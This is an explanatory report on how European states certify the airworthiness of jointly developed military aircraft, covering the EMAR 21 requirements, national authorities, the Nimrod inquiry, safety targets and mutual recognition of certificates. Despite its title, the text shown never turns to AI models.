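# Military airworthiness certification of jointly developed aircraft, and what it suggests for jointly built AI models

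## What airworthiness certification is and why it stays with each state

Airworthiness is the fitness of an aircraft to fly safely in its approved design and condition. Certification is the procedure by which a public authority examines the evidence for that fitness and records its judgement in writing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies civil aircraft designs for all EU member states, but no equivalent body exists for military aircraft. Each state has its own military airworthiness authority, which certifies that state's military aircraft and oversees their safety, even when several states fund and fly the same design, as they do with the Eurofighter combat aircraft and the A400M transport. The makers of such an aircraft must therefore deal with a separate authority for each partner state.

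### From design to flight

The chain of approvals starts when the applicant, a company or a government office, agrees the certification basis with the authority. This is the list of requirements that the particular design must meet. Under the Ministero della Difesa's *Criteria for the Definition of the Airworthiness Requirements* (2025), the Italian defence ministry's rules for this step, if an aircraft already has a civil certificate, officials can keep the civil code and add special conditions and exemptions to suit the military mission. If the design is military from the outset, no existing code fits it, so they start from a catalogue of European criteria. A typical entry is the fail-safe rule, under which no single failure may lead to a catastrophic event.

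The designer then has to show compliance through tests and calculations, and give the authority a compliance statement with the supporting evidence. When a design is too immature to meet a requirement in full, the Ministero della Difesa's *AER(EP).P-23* (2025) classes the shortfall as a hazard that must be reduced by changing the design, fitting warnings or safety switches, limiting how crews may operate the aircraft, or giving pilots a workaround.

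If the evidence satisfies the authority, the authority issues a type certificate, a signed statement that the design of the aircraft type meets the safety requirements set for it. The certificate covers only the design, and a badly built aircraft of a well-designed type is still dangerous, so the factory needs its own approval. A production approval is an authority's confirmation that the factory is a competent organisation, and its permission for the factory to build and release aircraft that match the certified design. The Ministero della Difesa's *AER(EP).P-6*, a guide for officials who write aircraft specifications, lists what Italy expects of design, production and maintenance organisations: suitable staff and equipment, access to the relevant data, good records, a management system, and a way of reporting and handling incidents. Once approved, the factory signs for each aircraft it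 releases.

A prototype has to fly before anyone can certify its design, and a new aircraft has to fly before its customer accepts it. For these flights the authority issues a permit to fly, which covers a particular aircraft that does not yet hold its normal certificate. The authority vouches for less with a permit than with a certificate, and it can accept more risk. For experimental flying, Italian officials may adjust the numerical safety target case by case, based on how long the aircraft is at risk, whether it stays over a closed test range, and who owns it and would bear the cost of a crash.

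Military aircraft need an extra approval that has no close civil counterpart, because somebody must answer for the danger to the crew. Under *RA 1230*, a rule on safety targets from the British regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, that person is the operating duty holder, who is responsible for the "risk to life" in a fleet. The type airworthiness authority, an official who despite the title works on the ministry's project side and not for the regulator, declares how safe the finished design is. The duty holder must accept that declaration before the aircraft goes into service.

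Two duties with similar names then last for the life of the fleet. Continuing airworthiness means inspecting and repairing each aircraft and replacing parts that have reached their age limit. Approved maintenance organisations do this work and sign for it. Continued airworthiness means correcting design faults found after certification. In Britain the type airworthiness authority must compare every reported unsafe condition with the assumptions behind the original safety figures, because a fault in service may show that one of those assumptions was wrong.

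### Certification and qualification

Qualification is proof that a military aircraft performs as its contract specifies, whereas certification concerns its safety. For a tanker, certification covers whether it can safely refuel another aircraft in flight, and qualification covers whether it meets a contract requirement such as delivering at least 100 litres of fuel a minute. A tanker that delivered only 80 litres a minute could still be airworthy, but the customer could refuse to pay for it.

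In practice the same test flights often supply evidence for both, and running the two processes together saves money. It also lets engineers see early whether a change made to improve performance has harmed safety. In Italy, officials recognise both results at once in a procedure called homologation.

Some requirements concern both safety and performance. One is the probability that a technical fault destroys an aircraft. The Ministero della Difesa treats this as a performance requirement as well as a safety one, because an air force plans the size of its fleet around the number of aircraft it expects to lose outside combat. If the contract sets a lower limit on this probability than the safety rules do, the safety threshold does not change, so an aircraft can miss the contractual figure and still qualify for a certificate.

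### How safe is safe enough

Engineers set numerical targets for failure conditions, which are dangerous states of the aircraft caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all flight controls. A condition that could kill someone or destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which for large civil aircraft means no more than one occurrence in a billion flying hours (1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour).

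The Military Aviation Authority's *Transitional Arrangements for RA 1230* (2024) gives the origin of this figure. Past accidents suggested that technical causes brought down commercial aircraft about once in ten million flying hours (1 × 10⁻⁷). Regulators assumed that a large airliner has roughly 100 failure conditions capable of causing such a crash, and they divided the allowance equally:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flying hour for each condition.

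The divisor, the assumed number of conditions, is a convention. The Italian Ministry of Defence calls it arbitrary, and the British regulator now wants applicants to justify it for each military design, because a simple drone has fewer conditions and a complex combat aircraft may have more.

Military targets are ten times looser than civil ones. The older British rule, in the Military Aviation Authority's *RA1230 Issue 6*, allowed one aircraft loss per million flying hours (1 × 10⁻⁶) from all technical faults combined. The regulator attributes the difference to the different demands on military designs and to society's acceptance of higher risk in military operations. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 400 hours a year for 25 years will fly a million hours in total, so the expected number of losses from technical failure is one under the military target and 0.1 under the civil target.

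Since November 2024 Britain has set its targets for each failure condition instead of for the whole aircraft. The limit is 1 × 10⁻⁸ for a large aeroplane of military design and 1 × 10⁻⁹ for one based on a large civil-certified type. Britain made the change partly because a modern aircraft's systems are no longer independent of one another, which makes a total for the whole aircraft hard to calculate. The old target also counted deaths, so lifejackets and life rafts could improve a figure meant to describe the design.

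Italy has kept a limit on the total across all catastrophic conditions. Its rules of January 2025 allow 1 × 10⁻⁷ for large types derived from civil aircraft and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for military ones. Officials then divide the total by an assumed 100 catastrophic conditions. This gives the same limit for each condition as in Britain, but an applicant in Italy must also show that the sum stays below the total limit. Two authorities can agree on a number and still ask a manufacturer for different evidence, which is an ordinary source of extra work in a joint programme.

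Probabilities of this kind apply only to things that fail at random, such as pumps and relays. Software fails because of design errors, which produce the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances recur, so neither authority will accept a failure probability for it. Both instead ask for a disciplined development process, which must be stricter when a malfunction could do more harm.

Neither set of targets has a separate wartime figure. The Italian total counts only technical faults, so it excludes aircraft shot down by missiles. War changes how much risk commanders may knowingly accept. A military operator may intentionally fly an aircraft that is not airworthy if the mission warrants it, which a civil operator never does. Mechanics may patch battle damage by methods reserved for combat, and commanders may relax or waive maintenance. Britain also has a formal route for modifications.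 If engineers judge that a design change has taken the aircraft below its accepted level of safety, officials have to consider an "operational emergency clearance". If the evidence is merely incomplete and the engineers believe that the aircraft still meets that level, they consider a "clearance with limited evidence".

### The legal position of state aircraft

National control over these decisions rests on the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that founded modern civil aviation. The convention applies to civil aircraft and excludes "state aircraft", which include aircraft used in military, customs and police services. Governments must still have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft in flight when they make rules for their state aircraft.

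European law repeats this pattern. Regulation 2018/1139, the basic EU law on civil aviation safety, does not apply to aircraft while they carry out military, customs, police, search and rescue, firefighting, coastguard or similar work under a member state's control (reproduced in EASA's *Article 1*, 2018). The exclusion depends on what an aircraft is doing rather than on the aircraft itself, so it does not prevent a design intended for an air force from also holding a civil certificate.

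The duty of due regard is weak. *Article 1 Scope* of the previous EU regulation, from 2008, required states to ensure due regard to the civil objectives only "as far as practicable". The 2018 regulation drops those words and refers to due regard to its safety objectives. The European Defence Agency's *Military Airworthiness Authorities (MAWA) Forum Frequently Asked Questions* (2015), commenting on the older text, notes that the phrase softened the duty in recognition of military needs, and that states were entirely free to choose their method. A state could follow all of the civil rules, follow some of them, or reach the same end by other means. Italy modelled its minimum requirements for military aircraft on the civil ones.

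Under Article 2(6) of the 2018 regulation, a member state that wants to go further than due regard can place aircraft on state duties, including military ones, under the civil rules instead of its national law. The state notifies the European Commission and the agency through an online platform, as EASA's *Opt-In Article 2(6)* sets out. EASA's *What is the opt-in for state operations/ aircraft?* gives the main benefit as mutual recognition of certificates, which lets the aircraft move more easily within the EU and resell at a better price. This may suit a coastguard patrol aeroplane, but a fighter is a harder case because certifiers need access to design data, some of it secret, and an air force under civil rules would have less freedom to decide which risks its crews should run.

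### Five national authorities

The law leaves military airworthiness to governments, so they have organised it in different ways. The table shows who is responsible for what in the five European states with the largest role in joint aircraft programmes.

| State | Certifies the design | Oversees upkeep | Buys the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Armaments directorate (DGA) | State aviation safety directorate (DSAE) | DGA |
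| Germany | Military aviation authority (Luftfahrtamt der Bundeswehr) | The same authority | Federal procurement office |
| Italy | Directorate for air armaments and airworthiness (DAAA) | DAAA | DAAA |
| Spain | Director general of armament, with an airworthiness board | The same director and board | The director general's own department |
| United Kingdom | Military Aviation Authority (MAA) | MAA | Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S) |

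France and Germany both reorganised their military airworthiness systems in the 2010s, though neither was responding to a crash. In France, the DGA had shared responsibility for airworthiness with the armed services and other state operators, and a study found that duties were scattered and duplicated. The government formally established the DSAE in 2013 to regulate upkeep, but left design certification with the DGA, which also runs the procurement programmes. In Germany, a technical centre had certified designs while the services looked after upkeep, and this split delayed international projects. In 2014, Germany created a single authority that is independent of both the procurement office and the services.

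In Italy and Spain, the buyer of military aircraft also certifies them. The Italian directorate procures aircraft for the armed forces and is responsible for their cost, delivery dates and capability. It also writes the airworthiness criteria and issues the certificates. In Spain, the director general of armament is himself the airworthiness authority. The airworthiness board that assists him includes members from the armed forces and from INTA, the national aerospace institute, whose test centres do much of the technical work.

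States also differ over who holds the type certificate and is therefore responsible for the design once the aircraft is in service. In civil aviation the holder is usually the manufacturer, but in military aviation it may also be the operator or another government body. Britain gives the certificate to the type airworthiness authority, an official inside the defence ministry, while in Italy either a company or a public organisation may apply for one. When partners in a joint programme follow different practices, two or more holders may manage the certificate for one design.

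### Nimrod XV230 and the case for independence

Britain separated its regulator from the buyer and the operators after a disaster. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, exploded in mid-air over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling, according to *New air safety body to be launched*, a notice by the law firm Irwin Mitchell. All 14 service personnel aboard died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to look beyond the immediate cause. His report of 28 October 2009 identified systemic failings in how the ministry and its contractors had designed and certified a series of modifications to the aircraft.

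Haddon-Cave's central recommendation, as reproduced by the MAA External Audit Panel, was that one authority should regulate all aspects of airworthiness across the three services and DE&S, the ministry's purchasing arm. It would report directly to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. This reporting line bypasses those with a reason to want quick approval, since an air force needs aircraft available for operations and a purchasing office has a budget and a delivery date to meet. Safety requirements can add to the costs the purchasing office is trying to control. The Ministero della Difesa warns Italian officials that their decisions on these requirements have a crucial effect on development and production costs.

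The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, and the new authority began work on 1 April 2010. Its independence is limited because it remains part of the defence ministry, and project teams inside DE&S still manage much of the day-to-day airworthiness work under powers that the regulator delegates to them. One of the four rejected recommendations would have given the regulator the "release to service" function, the final authorisation for a type to fly with the forces (Toy, 2014, *5 years on from Haddon-Cave*). Outsiders audited the regulator in 2012 and 2014, as Haddon-Cave had asked.

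One accident and one inquiry cannot establish that Italy or Spain, where the same body buys and certifies aircraft, flies less safely. The inquiry did establish that an air force with long experience and a full set of procedures could approve a dangerous aircraft, and it gave Britain a strong reason to protect the body it had created. National rules elsewhere have a similar history. Air Vice-Marshal Martin Clark, then the British authority's technical director, wrote in AEROSPACE's *Harmonising airworthiness* (2015) that each nation had developed its own sovereign regulations, often from lessons it had learned itself, and had been reluctant to change them. Shrinking defence budgets made the cost of these differences harder to ignore, and from 2008 Britain was among the states that pressed for common European requirements. None of them intended to create a central regulator, which Clark wrote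 would have been "wholly inappropriate" from the standpoint of sovereignty.

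## How the European Military Airworthiness Requirements certify an aircraft type

The common requirements were written as a text that each state could copy into its own rules. On 10 November 2008, the 26 states then in the European Defence Agency, an EU body that supports cooperation on military equipment, agreed to form the Military Airworthiness Authorities Forum (MAWA Forum). National airworthiness authorities send the members, and the agency provides the chair. In November 2009, defence ministers declared their support for writing common requirements, which the forum calls the European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs), and putting them into national regulations early.

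### The forum's mandate

Authorities in different states were duplicating one another's work on joint programmes. The founding text, the European Defence Agency's *European Harmonized Military Airworthiness Basic Framework* (2009), gives a further motive: a coordinated military view would be a "counterbalance" to EASA and to military authorities outside Europe. The states agreed on a roadmap with seven aims:

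1. a common regulatory framework;
2. common certification processes;
3. a common approach to approving organisations, such as design firms and factories;
4. common design codes, the detailed technical standards for an aircraft;
5. a common approach to keeping aircraft airworthy in service;
6. arrangements for mutual recognition;
7. a joint European military airworthiness organisation.

The framework separates two parts of certification that a single authority normally performs together. A technical finding is the conclusion, after a check of the evidence, that an aircraft meets a requirement. A national finding is the formal act of granting a certificate. The authorities wanted to make each technical finding once for all the states, while each state continued to grant its own certificates.

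Membership commits a state to little, because attendance is voluntary and the state can withdraw on a year's notice. A two-thirds majority of the authorities present can amend the framework, and absent states cannot hold up a decision. The European aerospace and defence industry association comments on drafts but has no vote. The agency has no regulatory power.

In 2015 the European Defence Agency listed shorter development times, lower costs for new aircraft and easier maintenance across borders among the benefits it expected from the EMARs. Neither the agency nor the 2009 framework gave a figure for the savings or a method of measuring them. A sound estimate would have to compare a joint programme run under the EMARs with a similar one run without them, but joint programmes are few and differ greatly.

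### The family of documents

The EMARs follow the structure of EASA's civil rules, so they are familiar to manufacturers that already work under EASA. EMAR 21 covers the certification of designs and the approval of the organisations that design and build aircraft. The other EMARs deal with upkeep. EMAR M sets out what operators must do to keep each aircraft airworthy, and EMAR CAMO, added later, covers the organisations that manage this work. EMAR 145 applies to maintenance workshops, EMAR 66 to the licensing of mechanics, and EMAR 147 to the schools that train and examine them. The forum also publishes guidance on what the requirements mean and acceptable means of compliance, which are ready-made ways of satisfying them.

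The central document is the European Defence Agency's *EMAR 21* (2025), now in edition 3.0. An advisory group finished the draft in June 2024, and the forum approved the text on 27 May 2025 after a consultation. Clauses that begin with 21.A apply to applicants and certificate holders, and those that begin with 21.B apply to authorities. An M in the number marks a military requirement with no civil equivalent. For example, clause 21.A.M42 makes the type certificate holder responsible for integrating weapons and other systems into the aircraft.

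For a joint aircraft, clause 21.1(c) defines "the Authority" as the military airworthiness authorities of all the participating states. These authorities therefore share every duty that EMAR 21 gives to the Authority. The clause contains no procedure for reaching a common decision, so the partners in each programme have to agree on one.

### Application and certification basis

An applicant must show that it can design an aircraft safely, normally by holding a design organisation approval (21.A.14). A defence ministry can also apply if it has an agreement with a design organisation that has access to the design data.

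The application describes the aircraft and its intended use (21.A.15). The applicant submits a certification programme with the application or later. The programme contains the detailed design, the proposed operating limits, a proposed certification basis, a plan of tests and calculations, and a schedule. The applicant divides the tests and calculations into groups and assesses, for each group, how likely a failure to meet a requirement is to go unnoticed and how much it would affect safety.

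An application lasts five years unless the authority agrees at the outset to a longer period. The certification basis normally contains the codes that apply on the date of application, so designers have a stable set of rules. If the application expires, the applicant must ask for an extension and meet any changes the authority makes to the basis for the new date. Partners who expect a long development therefore have good reason to ask for a longer period at the start.

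The authority sets the certification basis and notifies the applicant of it (21.B.80). The basis starts with the airworthiness codes that suit the aircraft. If the design cannot comply with one of these codes, the authority can accept an alternative, provided that compensating features give an equivalent level of safety.

The authority must add special conditions when the codes do not contain adequate safety standards for the aircraft (21.B.75). This may happen because the design has a novel feature, the aircraft has an unconventional use, or no code exists for that class of aircraft or kind of operation. The codes may also fail to address a newly identified hazard or a danger found through experience with similar aircraft. A special condition must provide the same level of safety as the codes, or an acceptable level where there are no codes.

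Some aircraft cannot meet all the essential requirements, which are the general safety principles set out in the forum's framework document. The authority may give such an aircraft a restricted type certificate if it is safe enough for its intended use (21.A.21 and 21.B.80).

### What the certification criteria add

Civil codes do not fully cover aircraft that drop cargo, refuel others or carry weapons. For these gaps, clause 21.B.80(c) refers to the European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria (EMACC), a handbook of the design criteria available for military aircraft. *BMAR 21* (2022), the Belgian Military Airworthiness Authority's national version of EMAR 21, directs applicants to the handbook to find suitable codes, and to a companion guidebook for help with "tailoring", which means adapting the general criteria to a particular aircraft and its military use.

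An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a large military transport opens its rear ramp in flight to drop parachutists, a use that no code covers. One criterion that applies is the fail-safe rule, which exempts a single failure only if the applicant shows it to be extremely improbable. The engineers first identify what could go wrong with the ramp. If it came loose in flight, it could strike the tail and destroy the aircraft, so they fit two locks, each strong enough to hold the ramp alone.

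The authority then has to choose a standard against which to judge the design, here the British limit of 1 × 10⁻⁸ per flying hour. Suppose that each lock fails once in 100,000 flying hours (1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour) and that the crew checks both before every one-hour flight. If the locks fail independently, the probability of losing both on the same flight is:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

This is well within the limit. But if both locks depend on one hydraulic supply that fails once in ten million hours (1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour), that single failure releases the ramp ten times more often than the limit allows. The designers would have to give each lock its own supply or fit locks that stay closed without hydraulic pressure.

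Finally, the applicant has to produce evidence. The Belgian authority gives each type of evidence a code. A design review (MC1) would use drawings to show that the locks share no parts. Calculations (MC2) would show that one lock can carry the full load, and a safety assessment (MC3) would contain the probabilities above. The applicant could support the assumed failure rate with laboratory tests (MC4), and then run a ground test (MC5) by releasing one lock on a parked aircraft to check that the other holds.

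Designers cannot always provide such a backup. The European Defence Agency's framework accepts that some parts of helicopters, drones, and small or single-engine aeroplanes may not meet the single-failure rule.

### Evidence and the authority's findings

Once the authority has accepted the certification programme, the applicant carries out the tests and calculations and records the results (21.A.20). Before each test, it must check that the test article matches the proposed design and that the measuring equipment is accurate (21.A.33). Otherwise, a successful test might prove the strength of a part that differs from the one in the finished aircraft.

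The applicant must also fly the aircraft long enough to show that its systems are reliable (21.A.35). The standard is 300 hours if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine and 150 hours if it does not, though the authority can agree to a different figure. After completing all this work, the applicant declares that the design meets the certification basis. It also declares that it has identified nothing that may make the aircraft unsafe for its intended uses, so it must disclose any danger it knows of, even one that no written requirement covers.

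The authority decides how closely to check each group of the applicant's tests and calculations based on how likely an unnoticed failure to comply is and how serious the result could be (21.B.100). It considers the novelty and complexity of the design, how critical the technology is for safety, and the applicant's experience and past performance. For example, an authority might accept an experienced firm's calculations for a conventional cargo door but send its own specialists to watch the tests of a new flight-control system. It can review any of the data and witness tests or carry them out itself. The applicant must report difficulties that affect the original assessment of risk, and the authority must increase or reduce its checks if the risk has changed appreciably.

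The authority must issue the type certificate if the applicant has met its obligations, the authority's own checks have not found any failure to comply, and no known feature could make the aircraft unsafe (21.B.103). The authority therefore relies largely on the designer's declaration and checks only selected areas itself. This avoids a great deal of duplicated work, but an error can go undetected if the designer misses it and the authority has chosen not to check that area.

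A type certificate has no expiry date, but it remains valid only while the holder meets its obligations (21.A.51). If the holder learns of a fault that has created or may create an unsafe condition, it must report the fault within 72 hours, barring exceptional circumstances (21.A.3A). If the fault is likely to affect other aircraft, the authority issues an airworthiness directive, a compulsory order to inspect or correct them (21.A.3B).

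### Changes and repairs

Air forces modify their aircraft repeatedly over decades of service, so EMAR 21 has a separate procedure for changes. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's mass, balance, strength, reliability or any other characteristic that matters for airworthiness (21.A.91). Every other change is major. If a change is so extensive that the authority would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the applicant needs a new type certificate (21.A.19).

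A major change normally has to meet the codes that apply when the holder asks for approval, even if the original aircraft met older ones (21.A.101). Without exceptions, this rule could force an air force to redesign much of an old aircraft to install a new system. The authority can therefore accept earlier codes for parts the change does not affect, for changes it does not consider significant, and where the newer codes would add little safety or be impractical. It must treat a change as significant if the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction change, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

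Only the holder of the type certificate can apply for a major change in this way. Another company has to seek a supplemental type certificate, which covers only its modification. If that company relies on the holder's data under an agreement with the holder, the holder must confirm that it has no technical objection and promise to help keep the modified aircraft airworthy (21.A.115).

Repairs fall into the same major and minor classes (21.A.435). Replacing a damaged part counts as maintenance and needs no design approval if it requires no new design work (21.A.431A). A newly designed repair must leave the structure at least as sound as it was before, or come with limits that keep the aircraft safe (21.A.433). If damage is left unrepaired and no approved data cover it, only the authority or a suitably approved design organisation may judge whether it affects airworthiness (21.A.445).

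### Approval of designers and factories

Because the authority relies so heavily on the designer, it examines the design organisation as well as the aircraft. The organisation must have procedures to control its own designs and those of its subcontractors, and a function that independently checks the evidence of compliance before the authority receives it (21.A.239).

In return, an approved organisation can take some decisions itself (21.A.263). It may classify changes and repairs as major or minor and approve the minor ones. Within the terms of its approval, it may also approve certain major changes and issue permits to fly. For a military aircraft derived from a civil type, it can adopt a modification that a civil authority has approved, once it confirms that the modification does not conflict with the military certification basis or the intended use.

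A factory needs a formal link with the holder of the design approval, so that it builds from the correct data (21.A.133). It also needs a quality system that covers its partners and suppliers (21.A.139), which matters in a joint programme, where companies in several countries make sections of the same aircraft. An approved factory can obtain a certificate of airworthiness for a finished aircraft with a signed statement of conformity and no further proof (21.A.163). A manufacturer without a production approval can build aircraft under a separate agreement, but the authority must inspect each one and countersign the statement (21.A.130).

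Authorities can inspect design organisations, factories and their subcontractors, and EMAR 21 sets deadlines for correcting what they find (21.A.158 and 21.A.258). An organisation has no more than 21 working days to correct a breach that could affect the safety of the aircraft. For other breaches, the authority initially allows up to three months. The authority can suspend or revoke an organisation's approval for either kind of breach. A potential problem that has not yet led to a breach requires no immediate action.

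### Why a common text does not give common rules

The EMARs have no legal force until a state writes them into its own regulations, unlike EASA's airworthiness rules, which are law and bind national civil authorities. Each state decides when to adopt the EMARs and which parts to alter. The European Defence Agency asks authorities to declare where their national rules differ from the EMARs, but it relies on them to identify the differences. If an authority has misread a clause or has not noticed that its practice differs, the difference goes undeclared.

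States that copied EMAR 21 word for word could still certify the same aircraft on different terms, because each authority approves codes, writes special conditions, tailors the military criteria and decides how much evidence to check. The framework also allows authorities in a joint programme to set stricter requirements for national needs. The shared text gives them the same procedure and vocabulary, which makes disagreements easier to locate, but they still have to negotiate one certification basis for each joint aircraft.

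National versions also lag behind the common text, which itself lags behind civil law. Edition 3.0 of EMAR 21 includes two amendments to the EU's civil rules from December 2020 and April 2021, which took about four years to reach the military text. Belgium says it aims to comply with the EMARs as far as practicable, but when the Belgian Military Airworthiness Authority issued a new edition of BMAR 21 in September 2022, it still used edition 1.3 of the European text. The forum had approved edition 2.0 almost 18 months earlier. The purpose of the new Belgian edition was to attach the rules to a ministerial decree.

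| Subject | BMAR 21 (2022) | EMAR 21, edition 3.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial application for an aircraft | Three-view drawing and basic data (21.A.15) | Description, intended use and kinds of operation (21.A.15) |
| Certification programme | Plan, means of compliance, checklist and schedule (21.A.20 and its guidance) | Similar content, plus a risk assessment for each group of tests and calculations (21.A.15) |
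| Codes, special conditions and certification basis | 21.A.16A, 21.A.16B and 21.A.17A | 21.B.70, 21.B.75 and 21.B.80 |
| How much the authority checks | No separate clause for type certificates | Depends on risk (21.B.100) |
| Applicant's declaration under 21.A.20 | Design complies with the certification basis | Design complies, and no known feature may make it unsafe |
| Older aircraft | Those registered before 31 December 2018 count as certified (21.2) | No corresponding general clause |

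Some of these differences are mainly administrative. Citing a different clause number requires no new engineering, and the Belgian procedure also requires a certification programme before the applicant starts to demonstrate compliance. The risk assessment is a more substantial difference. Edition 3.0 requires the applicant to justify in advance how closely the authority should examine each part of the work, so a manufacturer that had prepared its documents for Belgium would have to add this analysis for a state that uses the current text.

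Any state that adopts the EMARs with an existing fleet faces the problem of reconstructing decades of design evidence. Belgium could not easily do this for every aircraft, so its rule on older aircraft accepts those already on its register. An applicant seeking a full type certificate for one of them need only establish the certification basis and the evidence of compliance "as far as practicable". Two aircraft on the Belgian register can therefore have the same legal standing even if one has much less evidence of compliance than the other.

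States also differ in how much of the EMAR family they adopt. Germany has turned the EMAR structure into a national set of rules, the DEMARs, while Britain decided not to adopt EMAR 66 and EMAR 147. British military mechanics and their training schools therefore remain under national arrangements, even though Britain was among the states that pressed for common requirements. Under the founding framework, the authorities reserve the right not to apply the EMARs fully for national reasons, but accept that this may give their state fewer opportunities for mutual recognition.

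## How one state's authority accepts another's findings

Recognition is one authority's decision to rely, within a stated scope, on certificates or findings issued by another. It lets a state that acquires an aircraft certified abroad reuse part of the earlier work, when it might otherwise have to repeat the whole certification. The state still makes its own decision and remains responsible for the result.

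The MAWA Forum's *EMAD R* (2025), first published in 2013, gives European authorities a common procedure for accepting another authority's findings. They may adapt it and use it with partners outside the European Defence Agency. Neither side needs to have adopted the EMARs, although similar rules make the comparison easier.

### Choosing the scope

An authority first decides what it wants to do, such as accept its partner's existing certificates, rely on its partner's approvals of companies, or share the work of inspecting those companies. It then defines two scopes. The recognition scope lists which of the partner's functions it will examine, such as aircraft certification or factory oversight. The programme scope lists the aircraft types and the documents that it wants to reuse. The authority needs a programme scope before it can accept a certificate for a particular aircraft, even if it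 has already examined its partner in general terms.

Recognition can be limited to certain kinds of approval for a particular aircraft. According to the Norwegian Military Airworthiness Authority's *NMAAs recognized by Military Airworthiness Authority* (2026), Norway accepts Italian type certificates, design approvals and repair approvals for one version of the AW101 helicopter. For the F-35A combat aircraft, it accepts from Italy only mechanics' licences and approvals of maintenance and training organisations. According to a table from the Italian Ministry of Defence (2026), Italy accepts recommendations, assessments and reports on the F-35 from the US Navy's airworthiness office. From the US Air Force's office, it also accepts the certification basis and the type certificate.

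Before the assessment starts, both authorities sign a recognition agreement. It commits them to providing staff by certain dates and records any legal obstacles, such as a company's intellectual property rights over design data.

### The question set

The authority under assessment describes itself by answering the Military Authorities Recognition Question set (MARQ). The forum drew the questions from two manuals of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, and wrote them as safety goals in four sections:

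- Section A covers the authority itself, including its legal basis, powers and staff.
- Section B covers how it checks the upkeep of aircraft.
- Section C covers how it oversees factories.
- Section D covers how it certifies designs.

Section A is compulsory because no recognition is valid without an assessment of the authority as an institution. The partners choose which other sections they need, so two states that only want to share maintenance workshops can leave out Section D.

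Two of the goals in Section A are that the authority has the power to issue or validate military type certificates, and that its staff have a right of access to aircraft, facilities and records. The authority has to explain how it meets each goal and cite the relevant national rules. Answering only "yes" or referring to a long policy document is not enough. The answers must describe the rules in force, not amendments it plans to make.

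The reviewers decide whether the authority meets each goal fully, partly or not at all. The goals form a hierarchy of up to four levels. An authority that falls short on a detailed goal can still meet the broader goal above it if the partners agree that the shortfall is insignificant or that another measure makes up for it. The reviewing authority can also carry out extra checks itself. There is no pass mark. The British guide to the procedure, the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Military Airworthiness Recognition (MMAR)*, calls the review "comparative and subjective".

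### The assessment and the visit

The reviewers first study the answers and send back questions. They then visit the other authority to confirm the answers and clear up anything still uncertain. The forum recommends that the visitors be independent, trained in auditing and hold a suitable security clearance. Several authorities can visit together, but each team has to reach its own conclusions.

In 2015 Italy, Germany, Spain and Britain used the procedure to recognise one another, mainly to avoid duplicating the certification of changes to the Eurofighter. The Military Aviation Authority's *Italian, German, Spanish and UK MAAs conduct Recognition* (2016) describes the exercise. The four authorities completed Sections A and D by the spring and exchanged their answers. In July, teams from the other three states spent three days with the British regulator, and in September three British officials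 visited each of the other authorities for three days. Senior officers from the four authorities signed the certificates in Munich on 28 January 2016, about a year after the work began.

The visitors learned of differences they might have missed by reading only the regulations. Spain's air force kept the register of military aircraft, rather than the airworthiness authority. The authority also relied so heavily on INTA's experts that outsiders often mistook the institute for the regulator. In Britain, the visitors paid particular attention to the type airworthiness authorities, the project officials who could approve minor modifications on the regulator's behalf. The visitors wanted to know how the regulator kept this power from conflicting with the officials' duty to deliver their projects.

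### The certificate and its expiry

After the visit, the reviewing authority writes a report that gives its reasons and lists any unmet goals and limits. If the evidence is sufficient, the authority issues a certificate of recognition. The certificate states the scope of the recognition, the national regulations the reviewers examined, and the version of the answers they used.

Both authorities sign a separate document, the implementing arrangement. It sets out which documents one authority may accept from the other, for which aircraft and under what conditions, and how the two will share information about faults and inspections. The current edition of EMAD R, dated 27 May 2025 (European Defence Agency, 2025), updated this part of the procedure. If an authority relies on a partner's certificate that proves wrong, the partner is not liable under the procedure.

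EMAD R sets no fixed expiry date. The certificate remains valid until its scope changes or the issuing authority revokes it, though the forum recommends a review every four years. British policy is stricter, limiting a recognition to four years with a possible extension of less than 12 months. Renewal repeats the whole procedure, including the visit. The Dutch Ministry of Defence (2024) set an end date of September 2025 for its recognition of the German authority but none for its recognition of the Spanish one.

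Between reviews, an authority must tell its partners about significant changes, including new regulations, a serious loss of qualified staff, and any change in its independence from the defence ministry or the purchasing office. A state can suspend or withdraw its recognition at any time by writing to its partner and to the European Defence Agency.

### What the accepting state still has to check

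Recognition concerns how an authority works. It does not establish that any particular aircraft is safe, and the reviewers do not judge whether the other state's design codes suited that aircraft. The forum explains that such an examination would take months, rather than the three or four days its members agreed on.

The accepting state therefore has more work for each aircraft. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA Recognition* requires the official responsible, the type airworthiness authority, to assess the foreign work in consultation with the regulator and deal with any difference that creates a risk. The official first confirms that the recognition is still valid and covers certification, and must then show that the foreign evidence applies to the British version of the aircraft and to how British crews will use it. The ministry also needs a contract that guarantees access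 to the evidence until the aircraft leaves service.

The cargo ramp from the earlier invented example shows why use matters. Each of its two locks fails once in 100,000 flying hours, and the original authority assumed that the crew would check both before every one-hour flight. Suppose that a British unit checks them only once every 200 flying hours. Each lock then has a probability of about 200 × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻³, of failing between checks. If the locks fail independently, the probability that both fail in that period is:

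(2 × 10⁻³) × (2 × 10⁻³) = 4 × 10⁻⁶.

Spread over 200 hours, this is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per flying hour, twice the British limit. The foreign calculation was correct and the locks are identical, but the aircraft would need more frequent checks to meet the requirement.

Approvals of companies need further checks too. To use a workshop that a foreign authority has approved, a British project team has to compare the foreign rules with the British ones and explain how it will manage the differences. The British regulator normally reads one of the foreign authority's audit reports on the workshop before it accepts the approval. It also arranges to observe a joint audit, ideally within a year of signing the recognition certificate. Even then, it does not issue its own approval to the workshop.

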